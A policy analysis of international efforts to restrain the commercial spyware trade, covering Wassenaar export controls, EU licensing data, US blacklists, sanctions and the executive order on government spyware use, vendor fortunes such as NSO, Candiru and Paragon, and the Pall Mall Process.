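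The researchers had the stronger argument about the text of the controls, although the defenders were right about its purpose. The remaining question was whether to trust officials to interpret broad wording narrowly. The European comparison helps the defenders less than it seems to, because researchers who quietly abandon a collaboration don't file complaints. The controls did visible harm at least once, in 2015, when HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version. Even Access Now, which campaigns against spyware vendors, described the controls as poorly understood, partly because the definition of intrusion software is separate from the items that need a licence.

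The US government dropped its draft and sought new wording from the other members. It also added security experts to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's programme for paying researchers who report flaws. In December 2017 members replaced references to the "operation" of, and "communication with", intrusion software with the narrower term "command and control". They excluded software that only delivers authorised updates, and exempted technology shared to report flaws to people who can fix them or to respond to cyberattacks.

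The revision addressed the researchers' most practical objections, but not all of them. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) still found many difficult problems with using multilateral controls on offensive security tools.

The United States issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It lets companies sell most of these items to most countries without a licence. Companies still need one mainly when the buyer is a government that Washington regards as a security concern, or when the seller has reason to know that someone will use the product to break into systems without permission. This rule is much closer than the 2015 draft to the original aim of keeping hacking tools from repressive governments. By the time it was issued, however, other companies had largely taken over the market that delegates at the 2013 plenary had worried about.

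### What happened to the exporters

FinFisher is the best evidence that the controls had an effect. Britain began requiring export licences for it in 2012, before Wassenaar acted, because it contained encryption that was already on the list. Its maker, Gamma, also had a German arm, and the FinFisher business came to operate from Munich, but licences were no easier to get there. Germany has issued none for surveillance software since 2015, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*, a statement by the Berlin legal group ECCHR.

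According to WorldECR (2023), a trade journal on export controls, Munich prosecutors allege that the managers then had a Bulgarian company serve customers outside the EU and a few friendly countries on paper, while people in Munich went on running the business. At the end of January 2015, about a month after the EU control took effect, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with monitoring software, hardware and training. In the summer of 2017, its spyware appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign site, disguised as an app for demonstrators.

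According to ECCHR, which took part in the criminal complaint against FinFisher, prosecutors opened an investigation in July 2019, searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, and seized the companies' accounts; FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former executives with selling the software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence (DW, *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey*, 2023). The European digital rights network EDRi noted in *Predatorgate* (2026) that the end of FinFisher had not led to the conviction of any executive.

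The causal chain is unusually clear. A coalition agreed to add an entry to a list, the EU made the entry law, and prosecutors used that law against a company that no longer exists. They might have built a case on encryption controls instead, as British officials had done, but a control that names the product is much simpler to enforce. The process took more than eight years from the plenary to the insolvency, and prosecutors acted only after campaigners and journalists filed a complaint. ECCHR adds that newer versions of the spyware kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey while Germany was issuing no licences.

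Late in 2014, before the EU control took effect, Italy briefly froze Hacking Team's exports on human rights grounds, then lifted the freeze after the company lobbied. In 2015 it granted the company a global licence that covered many countries. That July a hacker published Hacking Team's internal files, which documented sales to Sudan and Ethiopia, among others. Italy withdrew the global licence in the spring of 2016, soon after the murder in Egypt of the Italian student Giulio Regeni, which had turned Italian opinion against business with Egyptian security agencies. Hacking Team then needed separate permission for each sale outside the EU.

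The control meant Italy had an export licence to withdraw, but the leak and the murder explain the timing better than any Wassenaar commitment does. EDRi counts Hacking Team, along with FinFisher, as effectively shut down, which slightly overstates the outcome. A new owner took over Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, and in 2025 the Russian security firm Kaspersky found its latest spyware in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus.

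Switzerland, a Wassenaar member outside the EU, left licence applications for internet surveillance equipment undecided while politicians argued about them. Gamma was reportedly among the applicants. By early 2014 the companies had withdrawn most of the applications. In May 2015 the Swiss government instructed officials to refuse a licence whenever they had reason to believe the buyer would use the equipment for repression. Withdrawn applications are not counted as refusals, so the refusal figures understate how much the Swiss blocked. It is harder to say where the applicants went next, which matters because a vendor that gives up on Switzerland and ships from Bulgaria can still supply the same customers.

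### What the EU licence figures show

The EU publishes yearly totals of the surveillance export licences its member governments grant and refuse, but gives little detail about them. The 2020 figure comes from the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)434* (2022), the 2021 and 2022 figures from a later Commission annual report, and the 2023 and 2024 figures from the newest annual report, the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

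| Year | Licences granted | Licences refused | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39 | 32 | 45% |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

Officials refused nearly half of the export applications they decided in 2020 and almost none by 2024. Part of that drop comes from a change in what is counted. The 2020 figure covers three kinds of listed equipment, while later reports cover five kinds, plus unlisted products that meet a general definition of cyber-surveillance. The Commission warns that its new method makes comparison with earlier years difficult. But the figures from 2022 onward use the same method, and the share of refusals still fell by more than two thirds over those years.

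This could have several causes. Exporters may have learned which applications are hopeless and stopped sending them, in which case few refusals would be a sign of success. Officials may have become more lenient, or the mix of products and buyers may have become less worrying. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because the Commission reports destinations and types of equipment separately. They show that exporters applied to ship cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations in 2024, but not what they wanted to send to any of them or which destinations officials refused.

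Of the 320 licence applications in 2024, 233 concerned telecommunications interception systems and only 18, compared with 20 in 2022, concerned intrusion software, the category that caused the dispute with researchers. Either Europe exports very little spyware, which seems unlikely given the number of vendors operating there, or much of the trade doesn't pass through this licensing system. A company can sell through a subsidiary outside the EU or, as FinFisher's managers allegedly did, without a licence.

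The totals have other limitations. A licence permits a sale, but the sale may not take place. Some licences cover transfers within the EU, because a few surveillance items need permission even there. Only 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and again for 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. Sweden told the organisation that it leaves out information for secrecy reasons.

Human Rights Watch tried to fill the gaps by asking every EU government for the data it had sent to Brussels. Seven supplied documents, eight authorities said they had nothing to report, and the rest refused or did not answer. Those that gave nothing included France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters. The Commission had given two governments wording for their refusals. It defends its separate tables by saying that so few firms sell this equipment that a combined table could reveal who they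 are. The worry has some basis, since in a country with one vendor the type of equipment and the destination may be enough to identify the seller. But EU legislators knew how small the industry was when they asked for this information.

### The 2021 regulation and diverging national decisions

The EU tried to address the mismatch between Wassenaar's military purpose and the harm that surveillance exports do by rewriting its dual-use regulation in 2021, after five years of negotiation over a Commission proposal. The new version, which took effect that September, goes further than Wassenaar in three ways. Licensing authorities must consider the risk that a buyer will use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The Commission must publish an annual report on licences for surveillance items. A "catch-all" clause also requires a licence for unlisted products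 if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell it, that the buyer may use them for repression. Commission guidance from 2024 gives facial recognition, location tracking and video surveillance as possible examples.

The regulation requires authorities to consider human rights but leaves the decision to them. The catch-all depends largely on exporters reporting risks in their own deals, which is against their interest. Germany's licensing office tries to counter this by warning companies that "passivity does not protect" them, but the regulation does not require companies to look for risks.

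Bulgaria is the clearest example of how far licensing decisions diverge under this shared law. *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes licensing records for Circles, a company that had moved to Bulgaria from Cyprus. Between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria licensed Circles to export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The products included software for locating phone users, a system that most likely exploits weaknesses in the signalling between phone networks to intercept calls, and portable devices that capture data from nearby phones. The records don't show whether Circles delivered anything, and the company did not answer questions. Bulgaria's economy minister said that the ministry does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments.

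According to ECCHR, Germany licensed no surveillance software during the same years. The comparison is imperfect because much of what Circles sells is interception equipment, and Germany may have licensed some of that. Still, governments applying the same list and, from 2021, the same regulation reached very different results, and the more permissive one attracted business from elsewhere. Poland, a milder example, licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023 despite Rwanda's long record of spying on dissidents, and told Human Rights Watch that its review had found no risk of abuse. When Human Rights Watch raised the Bulgarian licences with the Commission, the Commission answered that member states "are solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

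Governments also increasingly differ in what they control. EU members can impose licence requirements on items outside the common list, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) carries the latest notice of such national measures. Spain, the Netherlands and France have adopted lists covering various emerging technologies. A member state can apply another's list but does not have to. These differences give exporters more rules to check and buyers more places to look for gaps in the controls.

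The Commission is now reviewing the system and in July 2026 opened a consultation on export controls, including those on surveillance technology (Yang, 2026, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input*). One of its stated aims is to get better and more timely data from member states.

### The 2023 code of conduct

While the EU was legislating, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway tried to bring human rights into export licensing without going through Wassenaar. They launched an initiative at the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021 and published a voluntary code of conduct at the second in March 2023. About two dozen governments endorsed the code, agreeing to consider human rights when reviewing exports that buyers could misuse for serious abuses, to consult companies and civil society, and to share information about risks with each other.

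The code could get around two of Wassenaar's problems because Russia had no say in the text and the code's explicit purpose is to protect human rights. States outside Wassenaar also joined, including Albania and Kosovo. Israel, the exporter whose decisions mattered most at the time, did not join.

For EU members the code promised little that was new, because the 2021 regulation already obliged them to consider human rights. Their endorsement is a good example of a selection effect, in which states sign up to what they already have to do. Bulgaria endorsed the code in the same year that the Circles records end, so the records cannot show whether endorsement changed anything there. The only figures from after the code was adopted are the EU's, and refusals fell from 20 in 2023 to 13 in 2024, the opposite of what stricter decisions would suggest. The totals omit too much detail for this to be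 evidence against the code. The code has no reporting requirement, which would have made its effect easier to measure.

### Russia's veto

The consensus rule gives Russia, like every other member, a veto over any change to the lists. This was tolerable while Russia had reason to cooperate, but Russia has used the veto repeatedly since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that Russia blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting their own controls. The best-known of these, which several governments adopted in parallel, cover chips and quantum computers.

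Work on the lists has not stopped entirely. SIPRI also recorded small updates, which is consistent with a close reading of the chairs' statements. After the 2022 plenary, the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, the chair reported only that work on the lists had "progressed" (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes*, 2022). By 2025 members had "updated and improved" them.

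Whether Russia has blocked any surveillance controls is unknown, because members keep their deliberations secret. When the European Commission summarised the new entries that the EU took over from the international regimes in its 2024 update, it mentioned nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise reduction equipment, but no surveillance items. Russia may have vetoed such items, or nobody may have proposed them. Adding and deleting entries both take consensus, so Russia cannot remove the 2013 items by itself, but it can keep new categories, such as facial recognition, off the common list.

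The EU has partly worked around the regimes' need for unanimity. In September 2025 the Commission adopted an update to the European control list that includes items on which the regimes could not all agree but which EU governments had endorsed (University of Liège, 2025). The United States and its allies have considered a more drastic step. WorldECR (2024) described discussions of a "Wassenaar minus one", which would either exclude Russia or carry on without it. It also cited an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that also criticised slow decisions and the single plenary a year.

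Expelling Russia would be difficult because decisions require every member's agreement, so the practical option is to coordinate elsewhere. Allies did this after Russia invaded Ukraine, when a coalition that the European Commission counts at 39 governments imposed broadly similar export controls on Russia. But those governments were responding to a war, and most had already decided that they did not want to sell to Russia. Surveillance vendors' customers include governments that have friendly relations with coalition members, such as Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, and Russia's veto does not prevent European governments from refusing those sales.

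## The 2023 joint statement on commercial spyware and US sanctions

Export controls give a government power only over sellers in its own territory. NSO Group operates from Israel, so European and US officials had no say in its sales. From 2021 the US government instead cut several foreign spyware companies off from American technology, limited what its own agencies could buy, and shut one group of companies out of the American financial system. In March 2023 it also joined ten other governments in a public statement against the misuse of commercial spyware. The statement is a pledge, whereas the American measures work more like a club, because a company that sells to abusive governments can lose access to American technology, government buyers or the financial system.

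### What the signatories promised

Eleven governments issued the statement on 30 March 2023, at the second Summit for Democracy. According to the UK government's *Efforts to counter the proliferation and misuse of commercial spyware*, they were Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Denmark, France, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined on 18 March 2024. The 22 September version of the *Joint Statement on Efforts to Counter the Proliferation & Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (2024) also includes Austria, Estonia, Lithuania and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 21.

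The signatories made five commitments. They promised to set up safeguards so that their own use of commercial spyware respects human rights and the rule of law, and to prevent exports to buyers who are likely to use the products for malicious hacking. They also agreed to share information about spyware and its misuse, to work with companies and civil society, and to bring in more governments. The last commitment included encouraging investors to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights.

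The first of the five promises concerns how signatories use spyware, so a government can keep all five and still buy it. The export promise applies "in accordance with" each country's existing laws and policies. The text has no definition of commercial spyware, no deadline, no reporting requirement and no procedure for removing a signatory. It repeats the signatories' support for the principles on surveillance and the export code of conduct that many of them had endorsed the same month.

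Israel did not sign. By September 2024, Italy, Spain, Greece, Hungary, Cyprus and Bulgaria had not signed either. All six had hosted spyware or surveillance vendors, used their products, or both. Poland is the most interesting signatory because its security services had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against the political opposition. The party responsible lost power in December 2023, and the new government signed three months later. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that Polish prosecutors said on 1 December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. Tusk says the previous government intercepted his communications too, so he had reason to want an investigation regardless of the statement. This looks like a selection effect, with the election explaining both the signature and the prosecutions.

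### What each American measure denies a company

The US government used four measures against spyware vendors. Each takes away something different, and each leaves a company with ways to carry on.

| Measure | First use against spyware vendors | What it denies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | November 2021 | American goods, software and technology, unless the Commerce Department grants a licence | Sales to foreign governments; American investors |
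| Executive Order 14093 | March 2023 | Operational use by US federal agencies | Sales to foreign governments and to US states and cities |
| Visa bans | April 2024 | Travel to the United States by the people concerned | Everything the company does |
| Treasury sanctions | March 2024 | Assets in the United States and dealings with Americans | Customers and banks willing to deal outside the American system |

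In November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) describes a "presumption of denial", meaning that American suppliers can apply for a licence to sell to them but officials refuse by default. In July 2023 the department added four companies behind Predator, a rival to Pegasus. HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* lists them as the Intellexa companies in Greece and Ireland and the Cytrox companies in Hungary and North Macedonia.

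The executive order, which President Biden signed on 27 March 2023, three days before the joint statement, deals with the government's own purchases. *Executive Order 14093* (White House, 2023) bars an agency from making operational use of commercial spyware if the agency finds, on credible information, that the product poses a significant security risk or a significant risk of improper use. Security risks include a foreign government having used the product against American officials, and a vendor keeping or passing on customers' data without permission. A risk of improper use arises when a foreign government has used any of the vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists, activists or political figures, or when the vendor supplies governments that the State Department reports as systematically repressive.

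An agency that wants to go ahead needs one of six senior officials, such as the attorney general or the director of the CIA, to certify that the product passes. The agency head must then notify the White House and wait up to seven days. Any of the six can waive a prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has dealt with the problem, for instance by cancelling the contracts that caused it.

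The improper-use test is the closest thing in this case to a club rule, since a vendor that sells to a repressive government anywhere can lose its business with American agencies. A company that earns $10 million a year from customers who would disqualify it will drop them only if it expects to earn more than that from American agencies. The only contract that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is known to have signed with a spyware maker was worth $2 million, so the incentive to drop such customers comes mostly from the hope of larger contracts later.

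The order has other gaps. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* points out that the order does not ban commercial spyware outright, and does not mention purchases by states and cities or spyware that the government writes itself. The agency that wants a product decides whether the order allows it, and the intelligence assessment that informs the decision is classified.

The State Department announced its visa policy in February 2024 and applied it that April to 13 unnamed people who had been involved in developing or selling spyware or were close relatives of someone who had. The Treasury's sanctions are harsher because they freeze a target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Foreign banks often avoid sanctioned customers too. In March and September 2024, the Treasury imposed these sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa.

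### Whether other signatories followed

No other signatory is known to have followed the United States in blacklisting a spyware vendor, barring its executives from entry or freezing its assets, and the joint statement did not commit them to do so. The nearest equivalents outside the United States are prosecutions under national criminal law, such as the German case against FinFisher's managers and the Polish charges. Greece, which was not among the 21 signatories, also convicted people over abuses of Predator.

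The vendors' lobbying is consistent with this. The journalist Vas Panagiotopoulos describes several companies hiring American firms to get restrictions lifted (*How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, 2026). The European contacts he describes had other aims, such as Intellexa's attempts to present its products to German security agencies in 2021 and 2022. Lobbying disclosure in Brussels is voluntary, so some contacts have probably stayed secret, but Europe had few restrictions for the companies to get lifted.

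The order of events also makes it hard to credit the coalition with the American measures. The listing of NSO came 16 months before the joint statement, and the executive order was already in force when the signatories met. Support from allies may have made it easier for American officials to keep up the pressure, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What happened to the companies

NSO's fortunes fell steeply after a private equity buyout valued it at close to $1 billion in 2019. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Biden Administration Should Continue Rebuffing NSO Group's Latest Lobbying Efforts* says the listing reportedly posed a serious financial threat to the company. NSO restructured in 2023, and at a 2025 trial its chief executive said it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. In October 2025, the company said American investors had bought control of it for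 tens of millions of dollars.

NSO spent heavily to get off the list. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) puts its American lobbying fees at $7.6 million or more from 2020 to 2024, and the Knight Institute counts $1.5 million in 2022 alone. Some of this spending predates the listing, when NSO was already seeking American customers. The FBI had obtained Pegasus for testing in 2019 and considered using it. In November 2025 NSO named David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and a former US ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. Friedman promised to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers.

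The company still has customers elsewhere. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, concludes with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. Starks's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026) reports that this was the first Pegasus infection Citizen Lab had forensically confirmed that year. A single confirmed case by September may mean that Pegasus has become rarer or harder to detect.

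Candiru, now called Saito Tech, hired a Washington law firm between 2021 and 2024 to get it off the Entity List, but failed. In April 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners bought it for $30 million, a deal that the Israeli outlet Calcalist described as a way to bypass US sanctions. Candiru was still on the list a year later. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Citizen Lab traced Candiru infections at Al Jazeera to targeted advertisements that needed no click from the victim.

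Intellexa faced the harshest measures but kept operating. The security firm Recorded Future, which tracks the servers that deliver Predator, saw activity drop after researchers exposed the network and the Treasury imposed sanctions. In September 2024 it reported that the infrastructure was back, with changes that made customers harder to identify, and in 2025 it found signs of a new customer in Mozambique. Amnesty International found evidence in 2025 that Intellexa could still access its customers' systems remotely. The sanctions probably raised the company's costs and made it more careful.

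Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company founded by a former commander of the country's signals intelligence unit, took the opposite approach from the start. Its product, Graphite, can break into a phone without the user clicking on anything. While developing it in 2019, Paragon hired a Washington consultancy to advise on ethical commitments and on entering the American and European markets. It spent at least $380,000 on lobbying between 2023 and 2025. In late 2024 the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and merged it into REDLattice, a cyber intelligence company in Virginia. Israeli newspapers reported a price of about $500 million up front.

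Paragon, which was not on the blacklist, sold for more than 15 times as much as Candiru, which was. The companies also differed in other ways, including the quality and age of their products, so the blacklist cannot explain the whole gap. But a buyer who hoped to sell to American agencies had good reason to pay more for a vendor that could pass the order's tests.

The market as a whole does not appear to have shrunk. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh 2024) introduces an Atlantic Council dataset that links 435 companies, investors and individuals across 42 countries. A 2025 update listed 31 American investors, more than from any other country, with 20 of them newly identified. Better research may account for part of that rise. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar intrusion tools.

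### Lawsuits and safer phones

Technology companies were also taking action against spyware vendors, so US government action does not fully explain NSO's decline. WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, two years before the listing, over the hacking of about 1,400 users. In May 2025 a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later called that excessive and cut the damages to $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO is appealing the ban.

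The dates help separate the effects of the listing from those of the lawsuit. NSO restructured in 2023, well before the verdict, so the listing better explains its early trouble. The lawsuit probably lowered the price American investors paid for NSO in October 2025, when the $167 million award still stood. But it cannot explain why Candiru, which faced no comparable judgment, sold for so little.

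Lawsuits have also proved unreliable for anyone without WhatsApp's resources. Apple sued NSO in November 2021 and dropped the case in 2024, partly because it feared revealing its security methods. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a case against NSO by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose staff had been hacked with Pegasus. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

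Better phone security affects every spyware vendor, blacklisted or not. In 2021 Apple began warning users it believed spyware had targeted, and in 2022 it introduced Lockdown Mode, which switches off features that attackers often exploit. Google added a similar setting to Android in 2025. Such defences raise vendors' costs by forcing them to find new flaws more often. They may explain some of NSO's losses, but not why investors valued Paragon so much more highly, since Paragon's Graphite spyware had to get past the same defences.

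In one case, a technology company did more than any government to restrain a spyware vendor. In early 2025, WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted more than 90 of its users in various countries. Paragon then cut ties with its customers in Italy, where journalists and activists were among the targets. The executive order gives vendors a reason to drop such customers, but Paragon did so only after it was publicly exposed.

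### The partial American reversal

The dispute over Paragon's contract with ICE began before President Trump returned to office. The agency signed the $2 million deal for licences, hardware, maintenance and training on 27 September 2024. On 8 October the Biden administration issued a stop-work order while it checked whether the contract complied with the executive order. The stop-work order remained in place for almost 11 months.

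ICE lifted the stop-work order on its Paragon contract on 30 August 2025. The independent journalist Jack Poulson found the change in procurement records and reported it in *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon*. Poulson linked the decision to Paragon's new American ownership. That is plausible, but the change of president explains it at least as well, since the sale had gone through eight months earlier. The "Biden Order" in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *ICE to Gain Access to Spyware After Biden Order Dropped* (2025) is the stop-work order on this one contract. The administration did not revoke the executive order.

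At the end of December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, while leaving others in place. Bloomberg Law's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2025) called it a partial reversal of the first American sanctions over the misuse of phone spyware. A US official told Reuters that the three had shown they had separated themselves from Intellexa. If so, the decision is consistent with sanctions working as intended, because the prospect of having sanctions lifted gives people a reason to leave a sanctioned company. In February 2026, however, a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with Predator abuses.

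ICE closed the Paragon contract on 20 January 2026, but what followed is less clear. In a letter of 1 April, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, acknowledged that he had approved the use of a spyware tool by Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. Lyons did not name the tool but said that the agency complied with the executive order, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon, but declined to say whether the agency could still use Paragon's tools through a third party, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). NPR found no ICE contract with REDLattice in federal records.

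Congress and the press have had little success finding out more. Staff of the Senate's homeland security committee asked for a briefing in December 2025 and again in January 2026. By late July they had received no substantive response, according to HSGAC (2026), their letter asking the agency whether ICE had used Graphite inside the United States. The news site 404 Media sued for the contract and received documents with nearly everything blacked out, as its article *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* recounts.

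The executive order was still in force in the spring of 2026. Panagiotopoulos cites reports that the White House did not plan to rescind it, and ICE still claimed to follow it in April. NSO remained on the Entity List in May, although Panagiotopoulos notes that the listing could become redundant if the company moved into an American corporate structure, because the list covers only foreign entities. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had added no names of any kind since October 2025, and warned that a static list loses value as buyers switch to new intermediaries. The same problem arises with spyware vendors, which often change their names and owners.

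### Did the pressure change conduct or only ownership?

On one reading, the prospect of American business made companies behave better for as long as the US government was willing to withhold it. The clearest example is Sandvine, a Canadian-founded company that makes network equipment rather than spyware. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine overhauled its business, said that it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, and came off the list that October. Paragon's early interest in ethical commitments also supports this reading, though it dates from four years before the executive order. American customers were already attractive, and the order at most made the conditions for selling to them explicit.

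The other reading is that the pressure mainly moved spyware companies into American hands. Within about ten months, American buyers acquired Paragon, Candiru and NSO. US listing had made two of them cheap, and American ownership offered a possible way around restrictions written for foreigners. But the executive order's improper-use test does not exempt American-owned vendors, so agencies should still refuse to buy a product that foreign governments have used against journalists. Treating a change of owner as a remedy would defeat the purpose of the order.

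American ownership could still improve matters, because American courts and congressional committees have more power over an American company than over an Israeli one. So far there is little sign of that. Senator Ron Wyden's staff tried for weeks in 2026 to arrange a briefing with AE Industrial, Paragon's owner, until the firm stopped replying, according to Michigan Public.

Both readings fit the period up to 2024, since the same market that rewards good conduct also attracts American buyers. The evidence since then favours the second. Sandvine changed its customers because it had no other way off the list, whereas Candiru and NSO tried changing their owners. The Belgrade rector was hacked after NSO announced its sale to Americans. Whoever ordered the hacking, the new ownership had not prevented the use of Pegasus against a university leader who supported a protest movement.

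## The Pall Mall Process on hacking tools

The American-led joint statement left out several European governments whose own agencies had misused spyware. Britain and France tried to include such governments. On 6 February 2024 they held a conference in London where 25 states, the African Union, the Gulf Cooperation Council, and companies and researchers launched the Pall Mall Process. It is a continuing series of negotiations on how governments and companies should behave in the market for hacking tools. Greece, Italy and Poland took part from the start.

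### Why Britain and France began it

Few states can build a tool that breaks into a modern phone, but many can afford to buy one. *Harmonizing Recent Campaigns to Tame the Hacking Marketplace* (Landi 2024) cites a count of at least 74 countries that had bought and used commercial spyware. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that commercial tools were giving less capable states and criminals abilities once limited to the most advanced hacking groups. According to *Le processus de Pall Mall*, by the French diplomat Rolland (2025), the head of France's national cybersecurity agency called the trade a time bomb.

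The founding declaration, which the UK government published as *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), treats the trade in hacking tools as a security problem as much as a human rights one. It lists the targeting of journalists and activists, the spread of destructive tools to criminals, and the danger of unintended escalation between states.

The process covers what its documents call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. Besides spyware, these include hackers for hire, companies that break into systems on a customer's behalf, and the trade in exploits. Landi explains that the wider scope matters because a government that agrees to restrict spyware can still buy exploits and do much the same thing with them. In *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, Paulus (2025) expects that pressure on spyware alone would also push its vendors into parts of the market that officials watch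 less closely.

The drafters appear to have learned from the Wassenaar dispute over security research. Their working definitions exclude security tests that a system's owner has agreed to, and payments to researchers who report flaws for defensive purposes. They also exclude tools that governments build themselves, which Paulus considers a mistake. Landi gives an example of such a tool, an exploit that the United States developed and others reused in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017.

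Britain and France let governments that buy these tools join the process because they do not want to end the trade. The British cyber agency regards commercial intrusion tools as an essential part of many countries' toolkits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools* quotes an unnamed foreign official who said at a discussion in Washington in January 2026, "We do want that marketplace." A practical argument for including buyers is that governments are the main customers for spyware, so a coalition of states that never buy it would have no purchases to withhold.

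Landi argued that countries with a poor record, such as Greece, Italy and Singapore, should not help write norms while they continue to spy on their citizens, and that Cyprus should not take part while questionable vendors exploit its lax regulation. The organisers, Britain and France, were in a weak position to exclude anyone, since Landi found no recorded case of either country restricting its own use of spyware, limiting exports or imposing sanctions.

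### The Code of Practice for States

Negotiators agreed on the process's first detailed text in Paris in April 2025. Before drafting it, the organisers surveyed governments about their existing practice. Participants then submitted changes to a shared draft, and each government decided whether to endorse the final text.

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) sets out 47 recommended practices under the four principles, or "pillars", that the London declaration introduced.

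| Pillar | What supporters accept | Example of a recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Governments and companies should act lawfully, and there should be consequences when they do not | Limit an export licence to a specific user and a defined lawful purpose |
| Precision | Governments should avoid irresponsible use or reduce the harm it does | Use the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security or investigating serious crime |
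| Oversight | Someone independent should check what agencies do | Have a court, legislature or other independent authority review government use |
| Transparency | Buyers should know whom they are dealing with | Define a process for decisions about newly discovered software flaws |

Some of the practices would make a difference if governments adopted them. Supporters are to look for ways to bar irresponsible vendors from government contracts, much as the American executive order does, and to identify penalties for people who profit from abuse, including prosecution, financial restrictions and travel bans. The code also covers former government hackers who sell their skills, a source of proliferation that export controls miss. Landi mentions three former US intelligence officers who admitted in 2021 to working on hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates.

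Of the 47 practices, 17 consist of "exploring" something, usually "opportunities", including those on barring vendors and reporting on oversight. Others apply "where relevant", "as appropriate" or "to the extent possible". A government could fairly claim to have followed the recommendation on barring vendors after holding one meeting about it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* points out that supporters also do not promise to stop buying high-risk spyware or to tell software makers about the flaws that they exploit.

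The firmer practices often repeat existing obligations, as the 2023 export code did. Seventeen of the first 25 supporters belong to the EU and already had to consider human rights when licensing exports of hacking tools.

Supporters state that they "intend to regularly review progress", but they have no duty to report and face no sanction for doing nothing. To fill part of this gap, Paulus proposed that governments write national reports and complete a standard survey, and that a group of academics and campaigners track what each state did. France and Britain have since run quarterly workshops for supporting governments and say that they intend to measure the process's impact. In November 2026, however, nineteen months after Paris, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that governments were acting at national level but that there was no clear way to track it.

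### Who signed and who stayed away

The French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) put the number of supporters at 21 on the day the conference closed. The United States sent a delegation but did not sign at first. It had joined by 25 April, when there were 25 supporters, and by July 2026 there were 27.

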